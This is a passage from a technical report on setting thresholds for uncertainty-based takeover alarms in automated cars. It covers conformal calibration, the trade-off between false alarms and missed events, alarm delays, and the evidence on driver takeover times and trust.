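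Order statistics give the size of this spread. With 200 drives and a threshold at the 191st smallest maximum, the true rate lies between 2.7% and 7.7% for nine teams in ten, and it exceeds 5% for about 45% of teams. A team that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold keeps the rate at or below 5% must use the 196th smallest maximum, which leaves only four calibration drives above it. This higher threshold will catch the same events or fewer.

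In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the average guarantee on robot arms, not cars. They calibrated the threshold on the maximum score of each successful run. On tasks the robots had been trained on, the false alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit in only 57% to 71% of repetitions. Part of the variation comes from measuring each repetition on a limited set of test runs. The result is still consistent with the theory, because the guarantee holds on average, not in every repetition.

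### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold has to be higher than the uncertainty in the most uncertain phase of ordinary operation, so it may be insensitive in calmer phases. Several robot studies from 2026, none of which tested driving, therefore let the threshold vary over time.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), the threshold for a robot arm at time t is

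Threshold(t) = μ(t) + b(t)

where μ(t) is the average failure score of successful runs at that time and b(t) is a margin. Conformal calibration makes the margin wide enough that a new successful run has at most a chance of α of crossing the threshold anywhere. Park and colleagues use failed runs to train the score, but only successful ones to set the threshold. As with a constant threshold, the limit on false alarms depends on exchangeability, and there is no limit on misses.

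*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares such bands with a separate quantile for each point in time. The separate quantiles are easier to compute but limit false alarms only at each point, not over the whole run. If a run has 20 stages and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful runs will contain at least one. The system also raises an alarm when either of two scores crosses its threshold, one for the current image and one for the predicted result of the next actions. Calibrating each score separately at 5% allows up to 10% of successful runs to end in a false alarm. False alarms accumulate in the same way in ThriftyDAgger.

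Liu and colleagues also try measuring time in steps since the start, as a share of the whole run, or in a fixed number of stages. All three suit a robot that repeats one task, but they suit most driving badly. Ten minutes into a trip, one car may be on a motorway and another at a roundabout, and the exact length of a trip isn't known in advance. For a shuttle on a fixed route, a designer could use position instead of time. For other cars, a designer could set separate thresholds for motorways and city streets, but each threshold would need its own calibration recordings, and false alarms from all of them would count towards the limit for the drive.

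### Bounding the miss rate

Limiting missed events as well requires labelled failures, and the binomial distribution gives the minimum number. If an alarm misses 5% of failures, the chance that it catches 59 independent ones in a row is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Catching all 59 therefore supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. If the alarm misses one failure, the same claim requires a sample of 93, and if it misses two, 124. These have to be separate failures of the kind the car will meet.

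Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, get by with fewer examples by accepting an average guarantee, and they test it on driving data. They turn conformal calibration round and rank a new situation among labelled unsafe ones:

1. A prediction model forecasts where nearby road users will go, and the system computes how close they will come to the car. Road users in the car's direction of travel count as closer than those to the side.
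2. From recorded drives, the researchers collect the situations in which another road user really did come too close, and note the distance that the model had predicted in each.
3. In a new situation, the system raises an alarm unless the predicted distance is larger than in nearly all of those unsafe cases.

Suppose the alarm catches all 19 unsafe cases in a sample. A twentieth is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the alarm has a 1 in 20 chance of missing it. In general, limiting the miss rate to ε takes about 1/ε unsafe examples. Luo and colleagues recommend more, about 30 for a limit of 5%, to keep false alarms low.

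With 19 unsafe cases, the 5% limit on the miss rate holds only on average, while with 59 it holds with 95% confidence. If many teams each collected 19 cases, their miss rates would average 5%, but 38% of the teams would have a rate above 5%. With 59 cases each, fewer than 5% of the teams would exceed that rate. Luo and colleagues give a much larger sample size for this confidence, proportional to 1/ε², which comes to about 600 examples for these figures. Their formula has to work for any miss rate, however, and when the alarm misses none of the examples, the binomial count of 59 is enough.

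With too few unsafe examples, the alarm goes off too often to be useful. Luo and colleagues prove that a rule based only on ranks, with T unsafe examples and a miss rate of at most ε, must have a false positive rate of at least 1 − (1 + T) × ε. With nine unsafe examples and a maximum miss rate of 5%, at least half of all safe situations would set off the alarm.

The tests used two collections of real driving, nuScenes and one from Lyft, with about 50 unsafe situations for calibration in most experiments. On nuScenes, with misses limited to 5%, the miss rate stayed below the theoretical bound, and the false positive rate was under 1% in many set-ups. A situation counted as unsafe if the distance to another road user fell below a set value. This label is easy to obtain because ordinary recordings contain close passes but hardly any crashes. However, it does not show whether a learned controller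 was about to make a mistake. The ranking works with any score, including mutual information from an ensemble. With a poor score, the method would still meet the limit on misses but would raise many more false alarms.

Luo and colleagues also consider who can rely on a guarantee that holds only on average. Whether misses cluster hardly matters to a single driver, who rarely experiences more than one dangerous failure. It does matter to the operator of a thousand cars, because one unusual fog bank could cause many misses on the same morning even if the long-run rate is 5%. The two datasets showed no strong correlation between misses, but both consist of short recorded scenes, so they are weak evidence about a fleet exposed to the same weather.

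*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of ranking to detect when a simple simulated car has reached a goal. The conformal threshold had higher recall than a threshold chosen for the best F1 score (0.93 versus 0.83) but lower precision (0.79 versus 0.87). The trade-off would probably be worse for a handover alarm, because an approaching failure is harder to recognise than arrival at a goal.

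### Testing both error rates together

A threshold that limits false alarms may be too high to limit misses, and separate calibrations won't reveal the conflict. Podolinsky and colleagues test both limits at once for robot arms, using a method called Learn-then-Test:

1. Choose a limit on false alarms, a minimum share of failures to catch in time, and an accepted chance of being wrong, in their case 10%.
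2. For each candidate threshold, test on labelled successes and failures whether chance alone could explain its good results.
3. Keep only the thresholds that pass for both error rates. The pass mark takes into account that testing many candidates gives more opportunities to pass by luck.
4. From those, use the threshold that catches the most failures in time. If none passes, report that the data don't support the requested limits.

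An alarm counted as timely only if it came by the moment the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have stepped in. Gemini, an AI model, labelled these moments from video.

The last step is the most valuable for safety work. For false alarm limits between 15% and 50%, the method produced no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 repetitions. Every time it did produce one, both limits held on new runs of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, the false alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the repetitions that produced a threshold, and the detection limit held in 57% to 90%. Calibration by the maximum score alone met its false alarm limit in at most 21% of repetitions on unfamiliar tasks. This comparison favours the joint test, because it could leave out the hardest cases while calibration by the maximum score had to produce a threshold every time. Most drivers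 would also want a false alarm limit below 15% per run.

To apply the numbers above to a car, an engineer can take 200 nominal drives and set the threshold at the 196th smallest of the drives' maximum scores, which limits false alarms to 5% of drives at 95% confidence. The engineer then tests this fixed threshold on 59 independent labelled failures. If it catches all of them in time, the miss rate is below 5% at 95% confidence, and both statements hold together with at least 90% confidence. If one failure scores below the threshold, the engineer can't lower the threshold to catch it, because the limit on false alarms would no longer hold. The engineer can instead collect more drives, accept a looser limit or find a better score.

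Limits on both rates also give a lower limit on precision, once someone can estimate how common failures are. If a share π of runs end in failure, the alarm catches at least a share β of them, and at most a share α of successful runs have a false alarm, then

Precision ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

For the robot arms, which failed often, this guaranteed that 58% to 71% of alarms were genuine, depending on the limits. If only one drive in a hundred contained an event, and the car's alarm met both 5% limits exactly, then by the same formula about 16% of drives with an alarm would contain an event.

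## Weighing false alarms against missed events

Drivers notice how many alarms they get in an hour, which depends on the false positive rate and on how many decisions the system makes. A system that processes six images a second makes 21,600 decisions an hour. At the false positive rate of 0.28 that Michelmore and colleagues accepted in 2018, it would flag about 6,000 images in every hour of safe driving.

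Pooling scores into windows reduces the number of decisions. One-second windows give 3,600 an hour, and the quantiles that Grewal and colleagues tried then correspond to these rates:

| Quantile | Share of nominal windows flagged | Flagged windows per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 180 | 20 seconds |
| 0.99 | 1% | 36 | 100 seconds |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 3.6 | 17 minutes |
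| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 0.36 | 2.8 hours |
| 0.99999 | 0.001% | 0.036 | 28 hours |

The table assumes that the thresholds produce the planned rates. If a Gamma curve were wrongly fitted to log-normal scores, as in the earlier example, the threshold in the last row would cause a false alarm about every 70 minutes.

### From flagged windows to alarms

High scores usually come in runs, and the driver hears each run as one alarm:

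Alarms per hour = flagged windows per hour / average number of windows in a run

If 36 flagged windows come in runs of six, the driver hears six alarms an hour, each lasting six seconds. If the 6,000 images come in runs of ten seconds, the driver hears about 100 alarms an hour, which still last nearly 17 minutes in total. An hourly average can hide clusters, such as a month without alarms followed by a dozen on one foggy morning.

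Designers can also merge alarms separated by short gaps. In *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026), one volunteer's phone raised 304 false alarms in 57 hours, but merging them with a 30-minute timeout reduced the count to 20. In a car, a timeout that long could silence the alarm for a second, unrelated event, so a few seconds would be safer.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small monitor to predict whether a learned planner's path would come within a metre of another road user, and tested it on real recordings. They counted each run of flagged frames as one alarm, which was false if no such conflict occurred during the run or in the next three seconds. At one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor detected 34% to 54% of conflicts, depending on the planner. At one every 30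 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. They had only 50 minutes of test driving, so they could not measure rates as low as one false alarm an hour.

Even at a fixed threshold, the false alarm rate depends on the unit used to count alarms. At one setting, the takeover alarm that Wang and Zhou tested went off falsely in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10.0% of the longer windows that contained them. They note that neither figure is a rate per hour of driving. BATON uses an hourly limit on false alarms, and its best detector caught 28% of takeovers at one false alarm an hour.

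### When events are rare

Suppose a controller needs human help once in 1,000 hours, and its alarm catches 95% of these events but also sounds falsely 0.1 times an hour. In 1,000 hours, the driver hears an average of 100 false alarms and 0.95 genuine ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Someone who drives an hour a day would get a false alarm about every ten days and a genuine one about every three years.

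For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one per 1,050 hours, or one in 3.8 million one-second windows. A curve fitted to a few thousand windows cannot support a threshold that extreme.

The same alarm would look excellent on an early prototype that needs help once an hour, because about 90% of its alerts would be genuine. That share falls as the controller improves and needs help less often.

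When collisions are rare, even a sensitive alarm with a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument about collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*.

### The price of a miss

To compare thresholds, a designer can add up the expected cost of both errors:

Cost per hour = F × A(θ) + M × λ × (1 − R(θ))

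The best threshold θ minimizes the total penalty per hour, F·A(θ) + M·λ(1 − R(θ)), where A(θ) is the number of false alarms per hour, R(θ) is the recall, λ is the number of events per hour, F is the penalty for a false alarm, and M is the penalty for a miss. Only the ratio M/F affects the choice, so the designer can set F to 1 and express M as the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss.

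Suppose a lower threshold gives one false alarm an hour and misses 5% of events, while a higher one gives 0.1 an hour and misses 20%. With one event per 1,000 hours, the costs over 1,000 hours are:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 300 |
| 6,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 20,100 |

The lower threshold adds 900 false alarms and catches 0.15 more events, or 6,000 false alarms per extra event caught. It is the better choice only if missing an event is worse than 6,000 false alarms. This break-even number rises as events become rarer, from 6 for a prototype with one event an hour to 60,000 for a controller with one event in 10,000 hours.

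This calculation assumes that drivers prevent the accident after every timely alarm. If they succeed after only half, the lower threshold prevents half as many extra accidents, and the break-even figure doubles to 12,000.

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, apply the same reasoning to a single moment. If the probability of a collision is p, staying silent has an expected cost of p × M and raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × F. The alarm is therefore worth raising when

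p > F / (M + F)

If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the cut-off is about 9%. If it is as bad as 6,000, the cut-off is 0.017%. This rule requires a calibrated probability, which mutual information and variance do not provide. The probability must also be very accurate. Motro and colleagues prove that an error of ε in p can add up to ε × (M + F) to the expected loss from a decision. When a miss is as bad as 6,000 false alarms, an error of one percentage point could add as much loss as 60 false alarms. For most uncertainty scores, it is easier to count false alarms and misses at each threshold and use the hourly formula.

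When missed failures do little harm, the best choice may be to have no alarm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) weighed false alarms against missed failures for simulated robot arms. A false alarm stopped a run that would have succeeded and forced a restart, whereas a missed failure only wasted time until the run timed out. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor, tuned for a 5% false alarm rate, had a rate of 7.25% on new runs, while its break-even rate was 1.01%. When the researchers instead chose thresholds by weighing the harm from each kind of error, five of eight set-ups raised no alarms on the test runs. These limits don't apply to cars, because a crash does far more harm than a timeout, but they show that a detection score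 is a poor guide to whether an alarm is worth having.

### Prices hidden in other rules

Choosing a threshold by F3 also fixes how many additional false alarms are acceptable for catching one more event. For small changes, that number is 10/F3 − 1, which is 9 when F3 is close to 1 and 19 when it is 0.5. But this ratio applies to the counts in the test set, where events are usually far more common than on the road.

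On a test set with 100 events and ten hours of nominal driving, the lower of the two thresholds above has an F3 of 0.95 and the higher one 0.82. On the road, 100 events would come with 100,000 hours of driving, and the scores would be 0.009 and 0.073. The ranking reverses although neither alarm has changed. Neither F3 comparison settles which threshold is better, since that depends on how much harm a miss does.

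A team that requires a recall of 0.95 is also accepting some number of extra false alarms for each extra event caught, even if nobody calculates it. In the example, raising recall from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 6,000 false alarms per extra event. This ratio can be much higher near the end of the ROC curve. In the earlier calibration set of five events and ten eventless stretches, catching the last event added false alarms in half of the eventless stretches. With ten-second stretches and one event per 1,000 hours, that would be 180 more false alarms an hour, or 900,000 for each extra event caught. A fixed limit on false alarms also implies such a ratio, so it is worth calculating it at the chosen threshold and checking whether it is justified.

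Another common rule picks the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Xiong and colleagues used it in simulated scenarios where about half of all samples were positive, so a miss and a false alarm counted about equally. If a designer applied it to one-second windows on a road with one event per 1,000 hours, one miss would count as much as 3.6 million falsely flagged windows.

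### Waiting for several high windows

A designer can change the balance between false alarms and missed events without changing the uncertainty score, by having the system raise an alarm only after a set number of consecutive readings above the threshold. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a study of alarms in business processes, calls this "delayed firing". The study optimises the threshold and the number of readings together, because a longer wait may allow a lower threshold.

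Waiting for a second flagged window in a row before handing over control filters out brief spikes in uncertainty but does little about long runs. With the threshold at the 0.99 quantile, this would cut false alarms from 36 an hour to about 0.36 if one-second windows were independent. But if each flagged window has an 80% chance of being followed by another, runs last five windows on average, and waiting only cuts false alarms from 7.2 an hour to 5.8.

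Hospitals have used alarm delays on patient monitors. According to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a 14-second delay halved false alarms in an intensive care unit, and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. In trauma resuscitation, a two-second delay reduced all alarms by an estimated 25%, and a five-second delay by an estimated 49%.

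Waiting for the uncertainty score to stay above the threshold for k windows of w seconds delays the alarm by (k − 1) × w seconds. A car rarely has time for a long delay. In five simulated crashes that Michelmore and colleagues examined, the score first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. If the score had stayed high throughout, a two-second delay would have left 1.5 to 5.5 seconds between the alarm and the impact.

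Even a short delay can remove much of an alarm's benefit. With false alarms in 2.3% of windows, Wang and Zhou's alarm detected 102 of 308 takeovers, but only 61 of the 102 at least one second early. A one-second delay would therefore have made at least 41 of the detections too late.

Requiring three high windows out of the last five is less strict than requiring consecutive high windows, because one dip doesn't restart the count. It still delays the alarm by at least two windows and misses events that cause only a single spike.

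### Separate on and off thresholds

A score that hovers around the threshold can switch an alarm on and off repeatedly. If the threshold is 0.60 and successive scores are 0.61, 0.58, 0.62, 0.57, 0.63 and 0.38, the driver hears three alarms. The driver would hear only one if the alarm started above 0.60 but didn't stop until the score fell below 0.40.

The lower off threshold keeps the alarm on for longer, and a second event during that time triggers no new signal. It doesn't delay the first alarm or change which events can trigger one. The off threshold also has to be well above typical nominal scores. If the median nominal score is 0.45, an alarm that stops only below 0.40 could continue long after the road has returned to normal.

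*Preliminary Human Factors Guidelines for Crash Avoidance Warning Devices* (1996), prepared for the US road safety agency NHTSA, recommends that a warning stop automatically when its cause is gone. An off threshold that is too low keeps the warning on after that point. If the human has already taken over, the off threshold can determine when the car offers to drive again. A low setting is then safer, because the human stays in control until the uncertainty score has clearly fallen.

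### Slowing before calling the driver

With graded responses, a moderately high score triggers a mild action and a higher one calls the driver. NHTSA's guidelines recommend at least two levels of warning. The first, cautionary level comes earlier and produces many more false alarms, so it should be less intrusive. The second should use signals reserved for situations that need immediate action, to protect their credibility. (A later section describes an experiment with three levels.)

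Slowing also gives the driver more time. A car at 30 miles per hour that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 4.5 seconds instead of three to cover 40 metres, and arrives at about 10 miles per hour.

Slowing the car, the milder response, needs its own limit on false alarms. A car that slows at the 0.99 quantile and calls the driver at 0.9999 would flag 36 windows an hour for slowing, and each needless slowdown could surprise the driver of the car behind. If the car gives no signal at the first threshold, its own driver also loses the time the score takes to rise to the second. A soft cautionary signal as the car begins to slow would avoid much of that loss.

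Xiong and colleagues tested a stronger automatic response in simulated emergencies. Once their monitor's risk estimate crossed the threshold, the car braked to a stop. This cut the collision rate of one learned planner from 63.9% to 23.7%. Against vehicles approaching head-on, the rate fell only from 85.2% to 55.6%. Every scenario was dangerous by design, so the experiment could not measure the drawbacks of needless braking.

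In the robot study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the extra penalty for acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4 when the arm responded to the same alarms with a short recovery movement instead of restarting the task. On the two main benchmarks, however, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

Another option is to adapt warnings to the driver's attention. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center evaluated such a system with 26 drivers on a test track, 12 of whom also drove on public roads. Adaptation reduced lane-departure alerts by 88% or more and forward-collision alerts by 60% to 70%. However, the system may misclassify a daydreaming driver as attentive and withhold a warning the driver needs.

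### The case for recall

A false alarm usually takes a few seconds of attention, while a miss can kill someone. If each false alarm takes ten seconds, the 6,000 needed for one extra detection add up to about 17 hours. Most people would accept that to prevent a serious crash. On this reasoning, the lower threshold is better for severe events, even though almost all of its alarms are false.

At Level 3, nobody may be watching the road when the alarm fails to sound. False alarms are also easier to discover and correct than misses. Manufacturers can measure how often false alarms occur in ordinary driving and raise the threshold later. Misses may go unnoticed until there is a crash, so it can take years to discover that the initial threshold was too high.

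Some systems can accept many false alarms because a safe alternative is always available. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a lift whose doors must never close on someone. False alarms matter less there because people can nearly always take the stairs. Similarly, a car can accept many false alarms if it can slow down gently on an empty road, as can a test car with a trained safety driver whose job is to deal with interruptions.

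### The case for fewer alarms

An alarm can prevent an accident only if the driver responds to it, but the argument for recall counts every detected event as a prevented accident. In the same example, the lower threshold detects 95% of events and the higher one 80%. If needless alarms make drivers less responsive, the lower threshold can prevent fewer accidents. It prevents more only if drivers respond to its alarms at least 84% as often as they respond to the higher threshold's. For example, if they respond to 90% of the higher threshold's alarms, they must respond to at least 76% of the lower threshold's. Below that, the higher threshold prevents more accidents and annoys drivers less, so the lower threshold can't be justified however heavily misses are weighted.

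False alarms may also lead drivers to switch the system off, which reduces recall to zero. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a system that automatically steers military aircraft away from the ground. One pilot said a single false manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn it off. According to research cited in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a human with an alarm may do better than a human alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

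Needless handovers can cause accidents too. A person who looks up from a screen and grabs the wheel may steer worse than the controller would have. The lower threshold causes 900 extra handovers for every 0.15 extra events it detects, or 6,000 per event. If more than one in 6,000 needless handovers leads to a crash as serious as the one the detected event would have caused, the extra alarms do more harm than good, even if every driver responds perfectly to the genuine alarms.

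For a consumer car, the hourly alarm rate is a better starting point than the required recall. A designer can find the highest rate at which drivers still respond reliably and take over safely, then choose the uncertainty score and threshold with the best recall within that limit. A trained safety driver can be instructed to respond to every alarm, so the designer can start from the required recall and accept more alarms.

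## Whether the driver can use the warning

An alarm can sound before the harm occurs and still leave the driver too little time to prevent it. How often that happens depends on how quickly drivers take over, how well they drive in the first few seconds, and whether they have learned from earlier alarms to respond.

### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that suits all situations. In one collection of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the mean ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four manufacturers. Development cars normally carry test drivers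 who are already watching the road, so these times are probably a poor guide to how fast someone reading email would react.

Most of the other evidence comes from simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average times from 129 studies, only five of which used a real car. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

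| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Driver holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of signal are each based on five or fewer studies. Drivers with more time probably take longer because they don't need to hurry, so they may be able to respond faster than they do in a relaxed test. Practice, however, can make test responses faster than those in ordinary driving. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go months between takeovers and respond more like a first-time participant.

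Averages also don't show how long the slow drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, 29% need more than 5 seconds, 5% more than 7.8 and 1% more than 10.3. The test was not urgent, so the same people might be faster in an emergency. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that reported averages leave out participants who never responded.

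### The first seconds of driving

A fast takeover can still be dangerous. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected found quick responses with severe braking or steering when drivers had little time or a high mental workload. In a simulator experiment, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found that drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable when a pedestrian was involved than when they met a stationary crash scene. The type of hazard affected how they controlled the car more than conversation or a memory task did.

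A car can check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road, but *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these signs correlate only weakly with a safe takeover. The paper presents a model that predicts steering and pedal use just after a handover and updates its estimates of the driver's perception, sensitivity to risk and reaction delay as the driver acts. In tests with 41 drivers, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers than versions without the updates, and predicted them earlier. The aim is for the car to detect and correct unsafe inputs, so its backup system has to stay active after the driver takes over.

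### The time budget

Researchers often measure lead time on recordings, starting from the image on which the score first crosses the threshold. In a car, the alarm comes slightly later, because the system has to compute the score and may wait for it to stay high. The time left over is

Margin = lead time − computing delay − persistence delay − takeover time

If the margin is below zero, the alarm counts as a miss, even if it sounded before the crash.

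Lead time ends when braking can no longer prevent the impact. At speed v and with deceleration a, a driver heading for a stationary obstacle must start braking at least v / (2a) seconds before the car would reach it. For hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is 0.6 seconds at 15 miles per hour, 1.1 seconds at 30 and 2.6 seconds at 70. With a margin of zero, the driver can avoid the impact only with a perfectly executed emergency stop.

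Experimenters have generally recommended far more time. From the studies in their review, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average further allowance of 6.00 seconds. The total times that researchers recommended ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation and on whether they were aiming for safety, comfort or efficiency. (Regulations set their own transition times, which a later section covers.)

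By this standard, the three-second warnings that Grewal and colleagues tested are short, giving the average driver in the meta-analysis about 0.3 seconds between taking over and leaving the road. Drivers who are already watching the road take over faster. Using a statistical model, Zhang and colleagues estimated a takeover time of 1.62 seconds at Level 2, compared with 2.15 seconds at Level 3 under otherwise identical conditions. Three seconds may therefore be enough for many attentive Level 2 drivers, but it is too little to rely on at Level 3.

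Lowering the threshold makes alarms earlier, but a very early alarm can seem false even when it is correct, because the driver looks up and sees nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues cite this risk as one reason to expect that, as the available time grows, outcomes will improve and then slowly decline. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a suitable margin. This suits a planned handover, such as the end of a mapped motorway, better than an uncertainty alarm, because the car can choose when to announce a known boundary but can't control when its uncertainty score will rise.

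### Five simulated crashes

The 2018 study by Michelmore and colleagues gives times for five crashes. The table applies the budget to them, assuming the driver needs five seconds to take over. The third column subtracts only this takeover time. The fourth also subtracts two seconds for the persistence rule and 0.17 seconds for computing, which is the interval between images. The last column subtracts only the takeover time, but starts from the clearest peak in the score instead of the first crossing.

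| Crash | First crossing before impact | Margin | Margin with both delays | Margin from clearest peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s | −1.5 s | −3.7 s | −2.0 s |
| 2 | 7.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 7.0 s | 2.0 s | −0.2 s | −2.3 s |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 1.5 s | −0.7 s | −3.8 s |
| 5 | 6.7 s | 1.7 s | −0.5 s | −0.5 s |

Four of the five warnings are usable if the alarm sounds at the first crossing. With both delays, only one is usable, even if the score stays high throughout. These margins are measured to the moment of impact, so they don't include the 0.6 seconds that hard braking requires at 15 miles per hour. With that time subtracted, four warnings in the third column are still usable, but none in the last two columns are.

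Some of the early crossings may also be chance. Michelmore and colleagues chose thresholds that the score exceeded in 28% of safe cases. If safe driving gave an independent 28% chance of a crossing each second, 63% of crashes, or about three in five, would have had one between eight and five seconds beforehand even if the score contained no information about the crash. The study found early crossings in four out of five. This comparison is rough, because neighbouring seconds are not independent and Michelmore and colleagues don't state how far back they looked for the first crossing. But because chance could produce many early crossings, an evaluator should apply the same search to ordinary driving before crediting the alarm with early warnings.

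The five-second cut-off is also artificial, since some drivers respond faster than others. An evaluator can instead compute the share of drivers who would respond before impact in each event, and average those shares. With the log-normal curve for older drivers who had been reading, the average would be 80% for an alarm at the first crossing and 56% with a two-second persistence rule.

### How alarm errors change drivers

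A single false alarm seems to do little harm and may briefly make drivers more attentive. DEKRA's *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* describes an experiment in which participants read or worked on email while the car drove. The share of time they spent watching traffic rose by about ten percent after a takeover request, whether or not the request had a reason they could understand.

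False alarms also vary in their effect on trust. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that trust fell after 25.2% of false alarms, rose after 18.5%, and did not change after the rest. Some drivers may take a false alarm as evidence that the system is being careful. Trust fell more after events where the alarm failed to sound than after events where it sounded.

Drivers also regain trust quickly after a failure. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people drive a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway, with videos available on a tablet. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Average trust fell by 31% when this happened early in the drive and by 35% when it happened late, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the group with early failures, trust then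 recovered, and drivers watched the road more after the failure but soon returned to their earlier level. A designer therefore can't count on one frightening failure to keep a Level 3 driver watchful.

An assistant's repeated errors can affect whether drivers follow its requests. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* compares in-car assistants whose information was accurate 67% or 100% of the time. Reliability was the decisive factor in takeover time. Drivers also followed fewer requests from the less reliable assistant, but only when they had to ask for an explanation. When the assistant immediately gave the instruction and the reason, compliance did not differ.

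One problem with an uncertainty alarm is that it doesn't show the driver what triggered it. High mutual information doesn't indicate whether the cause is a cyclist or a missing lane line. A driving model that writes explanations could supply a reason, but human annotators judged a third of the explanations in Yu and colleagues' sample unreliable.

The larger gap in this evidence is that the experiments included too few errors. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) describes an experiment with eight takeover events per person, in which one group received four false alarms and another received no request in four of the events. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, set reliability at 93%, 80% or 60% for 60 participants. In the earlier example of a controller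 that needs help once in 1,000 hours, fewer than one alarm in 100 was genuine. None of these experiments comes near that proportion of false alarms, and a laboratory session is too short to reproduce it. It is not known whether drivers would still respond to such an alarm after a year, and the choice between a low and a high threshold depends on the answer.

### Failures without an alarm

When the network is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, the driver gets no warning and has to notice the failure unaided. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Each driver faced six failures in which the simulated Level 2 car gave no alarm and didn't react to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

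Drivers failed to take over in 14.5% of the events. Across the whole sample, they took control an average of only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 30 miles per hour, that is about the last moment when hard braking can still stop the car. Drivers took over 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and 1.1 seconds later for hidden hazards than for visible ones.

These results are probably optimistic. The participants had already practised one such failure, and the simulator paused as soon as they braked or steered, so a takeover counted as a success whether or not the car could have avoided the collision.

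Drivers can become slow to step in after long experience with a reliable system, and those who have never seen it fail are a weak backup. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* describes a test in which people drove repeatedly with a dependable Level 2 system before it failed at the end of the final drive. Of the 22 participants, 19 intervened only after passing a speed limit sign that the car should have obeyed, and two hit an obstacle.

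Drivers also respond less to inconspicuous failures. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) exposed 38 people in a simulated automated car to two screen failures. In one, the displays silently stopped showing the turn signals, and in the other, a ransomware message appeared. Drivers took over more often after the ransomware message, though this may be partly because the message was alarming. After both failures, they controlled the car's sideways position less well than the automation had.

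When setting the threshold, designers therefore can't assume that the driver will probably catch an event with a low score. Even forewarned drivers missed about one in seven events.

### Showing uncertainty before or without an alarm

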